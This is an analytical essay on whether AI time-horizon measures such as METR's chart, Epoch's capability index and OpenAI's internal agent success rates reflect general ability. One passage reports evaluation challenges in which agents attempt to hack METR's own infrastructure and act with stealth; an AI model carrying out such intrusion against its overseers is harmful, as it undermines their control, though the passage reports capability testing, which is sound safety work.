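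Agents that do take many steps give a result between these two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length cut the odds of success by a little over a third, compared with about 8% in the MIT study and nearly half on a typical METR curve. But the type of work mattered more than doubling the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are a company's internal estimates of its own agents, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

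### Was Amundsen's voyage three-fifths as hard as information theory?

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), Adam Scholl argues that time doesn't describe difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether this makes Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. He says tasks can be hard in different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel takes physical effort, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war takes skill with people, and Scholl doubts that any one unit covers both.

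He also suggests testing a measure of agency by whether it helps to explain why some people achieve more than others, since people are the only capable agents we know well. Nobody would explain Isaac Newton's success by saying that he had a long time horizon.

The Shannon example is stronger than the ratio makes it seem. METR's task lengths are meant to be the time a competent person would need. Most competent mathematicians of Shannon's day could have spent five years on the problem without discovering information theory, so his five years isn't a task length in METR's sense. Nearly everyone fails at work of this kind, but METR's method would record the one success.

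METR only needs longer tasks to be harder on average within a collection of tasks, which can be true even if many pairs of tasks break the rule. Taller people are heavier on average, though plenty of short people outweigh tall ones. One commenter on Scholl's post made this point by comparing the time-horizon trend with scaling laws, the finding that language models get predictably better at predicting text as they grow. No basic theory explains why better text prediction should lead to so many useful skills, yet it does. Scholl agreed that a measure can be useful without corresponding to anything fundamental, and gave the example of Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract puzzles that correlates with many other abilities. He still thought the evidence was stronger for scaling laws than for time horizons, and that it was unclear how much even scaling laws help predict when particular abilities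 will arrive.

Another commenter objected to the test involving Newton. Working memory, the amount a person can hold in mind at once, limits what people can do, so it helps explain why some can do more than others. Among aliens with vast working memories, it might explain nothing, because something else would limit them. AI systems may be like these aliens, so a measure that fails for people could still work for AI. But if AI systems have different limits from ours, there is less reason to expect that tasks that take us a long time will be hard for them.

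Task length can also predict AI success without showing why tasks are hard. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. The resulting horizons give a readable ranking of the models, but the paper presents them as summaries of success on that benchmark and warns against reading them as measurements of a mechanism. Such summaries are enough for forecasting scores on similar problems, but concluding that a system has a general capacity for long work requires knowing the mechanism.

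The same mechanism also explains the difference between two month-long tasks that Steven Byrnes and Richard Ngo discussed: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing new research into lidar, the technology behind Byrnes's laser sensor. Ngo expected AI to produce a passable summary long before an expert one because summarising isn't a "sharp" task, meaning that a slightly worse worker produces a slightly worse summary. To match an expert's month of work, a system would have to explore the connected ideas in the book. If the pass mark is low enough, the task can therefore require a month of reading rather than a month of deep work.

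### Four reasons a task can take a long time

Byrnes's two months differ in what fills them. There are at least four things that can make a task long for a person:

| Reason | Examples | What an AI system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tidying up a hundred files, reading a very long book | Speed, and a low error rate on each piece |
| Search | Finding a bug, or an attack that breaks a code | A quick way to check candidates, or a good idea of where to look |
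| Waiting | Watching a training run, letting paint dry | To check back at the right time |
| Depth | New lidar research, a data pipeline whose last stage depends on choices made in the first hour | Planning, memory, self-correction and recovery |

Human time is most misleading as a measure of difficulty for AI when a task takes a person longer because of its volume, as GPT-6 Astra's quick reading on the sabotage questions suggested. Volume makes a task harder for AI only because errors accumulate.

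Waiting adds even less difficulty. Amundsen's ship spent three winters without moving, so the Arctic climate accounts for much of the three years his voyage took. OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring training runs is unsurprising if a person doing that job spends much of the time waiting between checks.

A long search does not always make a task harder for AI. If an agent can test ten thousand passwords independently, the length only adds more of the same work. The task is harder when each failed attempt changes where it makes sense to look next, as when a doctor works through possible causes of an illness, because the agent has to remember what it has ruled out and revise its plan. Search time also often depends on the person's expertise, since someone who knows the trick can finish quickly.

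The argument from task length to general ability holds only for deep tasks, because these four abilities don't become more important with each hour in other tasks. We learn nothing about them from ten more hours of tidying files or waiting for paint to dry.

The mixture also matters to someone who only wants predictions. Take an imaginary system that succeeds at 40% of deep one-hour tasks and 10% of deep eight-hour tasks. On tasks that are long through volume, its rates are 90% and 85%. METR's curve through these points gives this one system three different horizons, depending on which tasks the testers choose:

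| Tasks in the suite | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deep | 40% | 10% | 37 minutes |
| Half and half | 65% | 47.5% | 6 hours |
| Only volume | 90% | 85% | Nearly ten working years |

Length can keep predicting success on average as long as the mixture stays the same. If the longest tasks in a new suite contained more volume than the shorter ones, horizons would jump without any improvement in the systems. Nguyen and Fithian argue that there is no reason to assume difficulty will keep rising with length at the same rate in suites that go beyond the current limit of about 30 hours, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it if the rate changed.

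METR excludes tasks that are just a series of short ones, which removes most of the volume, and its tasks don't involve waiting for colleagues to reply. The remaining length comes largely from depth and search, with a good deal of expertise in the longest tasks. METR's suite is therefore better evidence for the argument than the MIT tasks, where the researchers had done most of the gathering and searching before the model began.

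One could measure depth directly by replacing the worker halfway through with another competent person who has only the files. The more of the first person's hours the second must repeat to understand why things are as they are, the deeper the task. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors and maintainers comes close to this test. The contractors were slower largely because they had to develop an understanding of the project that the maintainers already had. The AI models also had trouble developing that understanding, so on those repairs human time and AI difficulty did rise together for the reason the argument requires.

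## Does task length rise together with other measures of general ability?

If finishing long tasks is a sign of general ability, models with longer time horizons should also do better on tests that have little to do with long software projects. The easiest way to check is to compare time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on dozens of benchmarks.

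### How Epoch builds the index

Few models have taken the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks. They used each model's overall score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions often aren't public. The expected score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR's:

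score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The calculation uses no release dates, computing budgets or task lengths.

The slope measures how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

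The paper used 38 benchmarks, and the index has 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. They include general-knowledge exams, competition mathematics, questions about videos, story writing and hacking challenges, but not METR's suite. A few problems could still appear in both the index and METR's suite, since both include cybersecurity tasks. Some of the index's benchmarks also resemble METR's tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of repairs to real software. But more than half of the 38 are sets of short questions, so the index is mostly a separate test.

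### How well does the index predict the horizon?

Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and kept the rest to check the line. They report an R² of 0.85. In minutes, the line is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They don't give the exact number of models, but they describe 13 as around half of what was available, which implies about 26.

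This line is probably the source of the rule that five index points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, C rises from 1.81 to 2.65 and the index rises by 20 points, so a rise of 0.19 in C corresponds to about 4.5 index points. Epoch says that a five-point gain "appeared to roughly correspond" to one doubling when the index launched, but doesn't say which success rate the horizon used. Naam applies the rule to the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The rule can hold for both the 50% and 80% horizons if they grow in proportion, and METR describes their trends as very similar.

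The index also predicted horizons better than a typical single benchmark did. Eighteen benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62.

### Why the agreement proves less than it seems

Better models are usually newer and cost more to train, so any two measures that improve over time will correlate across a long enough period. Epoch AI makes this point about its own correlations between benchmarks, using METR's horizons as the example. Those horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart fall in a similar order on almost any test.

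The single-benchmark results in Ho and colleagues' paper show that such correlations can be misleading. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, predicted METR's software horizons with an R² of 0.97. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. A mathematics benchmark is surely not a better test of programming ability than a programming benchmark. The FrontierMath comparison used only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few points.

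Suppose the horizons of a group of models typically differ from their average by three doublings, a factor of eight. An index with an R² of 0.85 would typically mispredict a model's horizon by about 1.2 doublings (3 × √0.15), a factor of 2.2. That error is small compared with the difference between the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-5. But if the horizons of models released in the same few months typically differ by only one doubling, the index would be no better than guessing the same horizon for all of them.

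### Models released within a few months of each other

Models from the same period are therefore the better test. The table below puts the index scores of six models from 2025 through Ho and colleagues' formula and compares the results with the horizons METR published that year:

| Model | Release | Horizon implied by the index | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | 79 minutes | 39 minutes |
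| o3 | April | 108 minutes | 92 minutes |
| o4-mini | April | 93 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is rougher than the others because it comes from converting a score Epoch published later back to the paper's scale. In addition, METR tested a June version of the model, while the score is for the March version.

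The two columns still rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). GPT-5 comes first in both, followed by Grok 4 and o3. So release dates don't fully explain the agreement, although six models are too few to be confident about that.

The exceptions to this relationship are large. Epoch AI's index gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 and o3 147.1, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either score. By the five-point rule, Gemini's time horizon should have been about 30% shorter than o3's, but METR found it 58% shorter. Claude Opus 4 had a longer horizon than its score predicted. It scores slightly below o1, a model five months older, yet its horizon was twice as long as o1's 39 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above Claude Opus 4 on the index but below it on time horizon.

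Noise could explain any one of these prediction errors. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from one hour to four and a half. But if the errors were only noise, Anthropic's models shouldn't keep beating their predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, compared with the formula's 37. According to AIgazine, an AI news site, Epoch used the index in December 2025 to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92. METR's measurements put the three in a different order, and Opus 4.5, which had the shortest predicted horizon, had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

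The gap between companies continued in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than double its estimate for Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Release dates can't explain that difference, but uncertainty might explain much of it, because the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

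The index seems to work better within one company. Anthropic publishes its own version, which adds results from its internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (May 2026), the statistician who writes as abstatisticalconsulting read the scores off Anthropic's plot and found that they fitted the logarithm of the 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99. The fit predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, reasonably close to the four hours that Naam gives as METR's measurement. The predicted 50% horizon of 40.3 hours can't be checked, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The plot seems to show only successive Claude models. If so, the index probably predicts the horizon well because the mixture of skills hardly changes from one model to the next.

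### A second dimension in benchmark scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* helps to explain why the misses favour Claude. It applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination uncorrelated with the first.

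The first combination accounted for about half of the variation. Every large weight in it was positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, as one would expect if the models differ mainly in general capability.

The second combination gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and running a factory in a video game (0.33). It gave negative weights to answering questions about videos (−0.35), predicting simple physical events from images (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model that scores high on this combination is better at agentic work than its general capability suggests, and worse at vision and mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. GPT-5 scored lowest.

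This dimension is much weaker than the first. It was only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape. GPT-5 scored low on it but still had the longest horizon METR had measured when the model was released. General capability evidently matters more. But GPT-5's horizon was shorter than the index implied, as its low score would predict.

Two models can have the same time horizon on agentic tasks but different combinations of abilities. One might reach four hours through high general capability, and another through moderate general capability and a lot of training on agentic work. The second would be worse at mathematics and at understanding images, but its horizon would not show this. METR's tasks can therefore overstate the generality of a model from a company that concentrates on agents. A measure made up only of mathematics problems would have the opposite bias.

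The imbalance may not be permanent. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude still has an advantage in software, but that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores.

Epoch's analysis calls the two possible explanations for the stronger first dimension the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers train all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

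The difference matters for the argument from task length because, in the deep world, a growing horizon would indicate growing ability in fields the model wasn't trained for. In the contingent world, horizons and mathematics scores would rise together because the same companies were paying to improve both, and they would stop rising together wherever the companies stopped paying.

Tests that developers have not targeted can help distinguish these worlds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. The index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. A score based on WeirdML did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.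 This fits the contingent world, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and training is easiest.

### Measures that score breadth directly

The index rewards good results on hard benchmarks, which isn't the same as breadth. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of economically useful work. Other researchers have proposed measuring breadth separately.

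In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on performance and generality. The performance levels above "no AI" are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. A narrow system is built for a defined set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman and narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging and general.

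"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from using the AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works on its own. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people decide how much autonomy to allow. A very capable system might serve only as a consultant because its mistakes would do serious harm.

A time horizon doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It measures performance on one family of tasks and helps to show how much autonomy would be practical in that family. It can't show whether a system is narrow or general, since a system built only for software engineering could have a horizon of a month. Morris and colleagues also did not provide a set of tests for the scheme, so two people can agree on its definitions and still disagree about which tasks a general system must be able to do.

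*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a set of tests for general ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence tests. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

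GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, yet the time horizon grew from a few minutes to more than two hours between them. Horizons can evidently lengthen a great deal without progress in one of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with "capability contortions", for example by letting a model take in a very long text to make up for its inability to remember. An agent that keeps notes in a file benefits from a similar workaround.

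The ten-domain score has problems too. Weighting the domains equally is a convention, and nobody knows whether ten abilities that describe differences between people are the right ones for machines. An average can also hide a severe weakness, since a system with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%. Separate tests of each domain don't show whether a system can combine its abilities over a week of work. A time horizon is better evidence of that, which is a reason to report both measures.

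### Lewis's objection to every scale

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability* that no existing scale measures how much better one AI model is than another. His argument depends on the difference between an order and an interval scale. Celsius is an interval scale because one extra degree is the same amount of extra heat at 10 degrees as at 30. With only an order, we can say that one thing is hotter than another, but not by how much.

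Suppose one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4. The first has 50% more right answers, and their odds of getting a question right are 2.25 times as high (6:4 against 4:6). The test is decent evidence about which of them is better at maths, but neither figure measures how much better. In Lewis's terms, one link connects the score to the thing tested, and a second connects that to the ability we care about. Scores can rank people correctly even when these links are loose, but they show the size of the difference in ability only if both links are extremely tight.

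The time horizon rose from under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, that step would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Measured in doublings, the same step is 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two-second horizon of 2019 and Opus 4.5. The data don't show which description of progress is right. Lewis thinks the horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks, and that the exponential shape probably comes from how long people take to do them. That fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that ability scores calculated without human times match METR's horizons almost perfectly.

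Lewis argues that the even intervals that make the index seem safer come from the formula itself. Ho and colleagues assume that the curve relating capability to score has the same S-shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. If the curves can have different shapes, the data determine only the order of the models. The benchmarks also change along with the models, because designers look for tests that separate the current ones. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, real progress could slow while scores kept rising steadily. The index relies on the assumption about the curve's shape to distinguish such a slowdown from steady progress.

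Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the index's 90% speed-up in April 2024 consistent with a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons that October. Lewis replies that the same measurement flaw could have produced both speed-ups, in which case neither confirms the other. He gives no direct evidence that it did, and the unchanged trend on WeirdML is a better reason to doubt that the acceleration was general.

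According to Lewis, the index's straight line and the horizon's exponential curve show the same progress on different scales. Under the five-point rule, too, steady gains in points correspond to steady doublings in hours. People who cite the index as evidence of steady progress may therefore be describing the same results as people who cite the horizon as evidence of explosive progress.

His objection matters less for comparisons of order. The findings that GPT-5 ranked above o3 on both measures and that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 swapped places don't depend on how far apart the models scored. Hours of human work are also a real unit for estimating how much labour a system could replace on similar tasks. But the objection does rule out inferring that a model with twice the horizon is twice as general, because nobody has a scale on which "twice as general" has a definite meaning.

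## Does success on long software tasks carry over to other work?

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index are short tests, so even a perfect match between the index and time horizons wouldn't show that a system good at long software tasks can do long tasks in other fields. A more direct test is to measure horizons on other kinds of work and see whether they are as long, and grow as fast, as those for software. METR made the first broad comparison in July 2025. Later evidence comes from tasks that only people can grade and from records of what agents do inside AI companies.

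### Horizons on nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, in fields such as contest mathematics, science questions, desktop computer use, questions about videos, and driving. The horizons for mathematics and science questions were close to the horizon for software, then about an hour and a half. The horizon for desktop computer use was much shorter.

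Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months across fields. At those rates, the horizon would grow 28-fold in a year in the fastest field and 1.6-fold in the slowest. If the two fields started with equal horizons, one would be 17 times as long as the other after a year.

If better coherence and error recovery were driving the growth, horizons should have lengthened at similar rates in every field whose steps the systems could already do. The unequal rates suggest that much of the progress was specific to each field. But some of the comparisons involve different systems. Tesla's driving software, for example, was trained on driving, so its horizon can't show whether language models carry abilities from one field to another. METR's results page describes "similar exponential trends in other domains", with horizons of different lengths. The trends are similar in shape, but horizons that grow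 exponentially at different rates can end up very far apart.

Video length hardly affected success on questions about long videos, so a time horizon means little for that kind of task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly answers 75% of questions about one-minute videos and 73% of those about one-hour videos. A curve through those two points wouldn't fall to 50% until the video was longer than the age of the universe. A person has to sit through the hour, but the answer may depend on one scene, and a model that can take in the whole video has little extra to do. When a task is longer only because there is more material to take in, the added length makes it little harder for AI.

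Gary Marcus made the opposite point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026). He wrote that METR's chart doesn't show that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and sensibly discussing its plot. The main obstacle might be the discussion, because no program can easily mark it. The video results suggest that it wouldn't be the film's length.

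### Software work without an exact target

Success may not carry over even within software. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code, which would take people weeks. These tasks come from MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with Epoch AI. The report also draws on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

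In MirrorCode, the original program defines what the copy should do. Someone breaking into a defended network has no such standard. An intruder who trips an alarm may not find out until the defenders shut them out, and the defenders can change the network in the meantime. METR's suite contains many cybersecurity tasks, but a program scores them all and none involve defenders who respond. A long horizon on those tasks is good evidence that an agent can find weaknesses, but weak evidence that it could carry out a long attack against people trying to stop it.

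### METR's judgment tasks

Success on a judgment task depends on expert assessment or becomes clear only slowly. The November 2026 evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review.

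Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgment because a design can look fine and still be useless. Suppose a model proposes giving agents a simulated shop to test whether they can manage a budget. A program can check that the simulation runs, but someone has to judge whether the shop rewards good budgeting or lucky pricing, whether an agent could pass by exploiting a flaw in the simulation, and whether METR would learn anything from the result that it can't learn from its existing tests.

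METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and a design has to be considerably better before METR would use it. In that case, models have improved but don't yet produce designs METR would use. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to show how fast they are improving.

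What we can conclude about the models from this also depends on how often a skilled outsider's design would be useful. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and what is missing. An outsider without that knowledge could design a sensible evaluation that METR had no use for. Similarly, contractors took far longer to repair METR's software than its maintainers did.

Missing context explains the philosophy result less well, since an argument is usually there on the page. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes, and the model doesn't have to run anything or recover from earlier mistakes. So models that can finish software tasks lasting many hours were worse than people at a short task. That would be odd if long software tasks measured general ability. But philosophy has no answer key, so the result depends on whose judgments METR treated as correct, and a model that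 disagrees with those people isn't always wrong.

Training probably explains part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's successful attempts so that it produces more like them. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the developer may not know for a year whether the choice was good. For the same reason, the 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

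Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

AI companies can see how well agents do on work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, covering monthly success rates from January to July, and a longer series in November using a revised method. The rates are OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. The human completion times are also estimates.

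From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type can be drawn through each month's two rates, placing each band at its middle on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). It gives these rough horizons:

| Month | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
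|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months that Newsroom America reports for METR's chart before the November update. The implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30% over the whole period. Agents improved a lot on the long tasks, but their success rate now falls more gradually with length, so it reaches 80% only on very short tasks. Both horizons are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, which leaves no data to check the fit. The 80% figures are also extrapolations to tasks far shorter than two hours.

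Success rates varied widely by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In OpenAI's breakdown of particular tasks, the rates were 79% for monitoring runs, 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

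Agents did better at communication than at software, even though developers have trained them heavily on software. These figures don't separate task length from kind of work, so the communication tasks may have been shorter. Context may matter more. Code for running finished models has to fit into large systems that OpenAI's engineers have built over years, and a new agent run starts with little of those engineers' knowledge.

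TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgment, planning experiments, software quality and reliability. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. A success rate that counted such work as finished would be too high.

### Is real work thirty times harder than the benchmark?

Naam concludes from these figures and a similar chart from Google DeepMind that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Google's chart, released with its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Estimates based on Epoch's index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

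Those longer figures are extrapolated by applying the rule that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon to models stronger than the ones METR used to establish it. The longest 80% horizon that Naam reports from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The OpenAI figure is one-fifteenth as long, though the models differ.

*Ambiguous requests.* Researchers sometimes ask for something vague or impossible, and sometimes an agent's tools break. Such failures have nothing to do with the agent's ability. They matter most for the 80% horizon, because if a fifth of requests can't succeed, even a perfect agent only reaches 80%. If a tenth can't succeed, an agent with an overall success rate of 46% is succeeding at 51% of the rest. The table applies this correction to OpenAI's October rates:

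| Share of requests that nobody could complete | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The curve gives 16 minutes without any correction, but Naam reaches 16 minutes only after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague requests and broken tools. OpenAI's agents must therefore fail short tasks more often than a curve drawn through the long ones predicts. Vague requests and broken tools would produce that pattern, since they spoil short tasks as well as long ones. They can't explain the remaining 33-fold gap, because Naam has already allowed for them. They might explain part of the 41-fold gap for Google, since he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted.

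METR gives every model the same tasks, while a company's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. They may keep tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that its researchers' habits are changing quickly. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark forecasts predicted, but the October tasks may not be comparable with the June ones. His claim about slow growth is therefore less certain than his claim about the size of the gap.

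The gap probably exists largely because people who already know a project work faster. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while an OpenAI researcher giving a task to an agent usually knows it well. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone like that researcher, its two-hour tasks would take METR's contractors much longer. Naam cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors and maintainers gives a range of 5 to 18 times, which would leave a gap of between 1.8 and 6.6 for OpenAI.

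A gap of three or four could come from measurement errors. A consistent error in the human times could shift METR's horizons by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, and the rule for converting index points adds more error. But some of the gap is probably real. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

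Naam is right that an 80% horizon of nine hours on the benchmark doesn't mean that an agent can reliably do nine hours of a researcher's work. But most of the 33-fold gap seems to arise because one figure is in contractors' hours and the other is in experts' hours. Sixteen minutes is also a poor guide to how useful the agents are, because a person who can check the result and try again doesn't need an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about headcount, the median was 40%.

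Naam's comparison covers only the research work of two companies. He complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. Even complete figures from every AI company would provide little evidence about whether agents can do long tasks in law or nursing.

### Two tests of paid work, with opposite results

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nursing, law and accounting. Its tasks take experienced professionals an average of seven hours. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than the expert's in about 39% of comparisons.

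A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and included animation, architectural drawings and video games. GPT-5 produced work that a client could reasonably accept on 1.7% of the projects.

The projects were longer, but length can't account for the whole difference. On a curve with METR's typical slope, a system that succeeds at 39% of seven-hour tasks should still succeed at about 16% of 29-hour tasks, nearly ten times the actual rate. The two tests also define success differently, so this comparison is rough. The scores are from autumn 2025 and newer models do better, but both tests used the same model, so general progress can't explain the difference.

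The form of the work is a more likely reason for the difference in GPT-5's results. GDPval gives the model the relevant files and usually asks for a document, slides or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index often asks for something that has to look or sound right, made with specialised software that agents use badly. A report with a mistake in it can still be useful, but an animation in which the character's arm passes through a table isn't ready for a client. GPT-5 could therefore do poorly on the Remote Labor Index and still be good at sustained work, just as a model that has trouble reading a screen could. But its results show that the time a task takes a human isn't enough to predict even a single model's success across different kinds of paid work.

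### The complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistic

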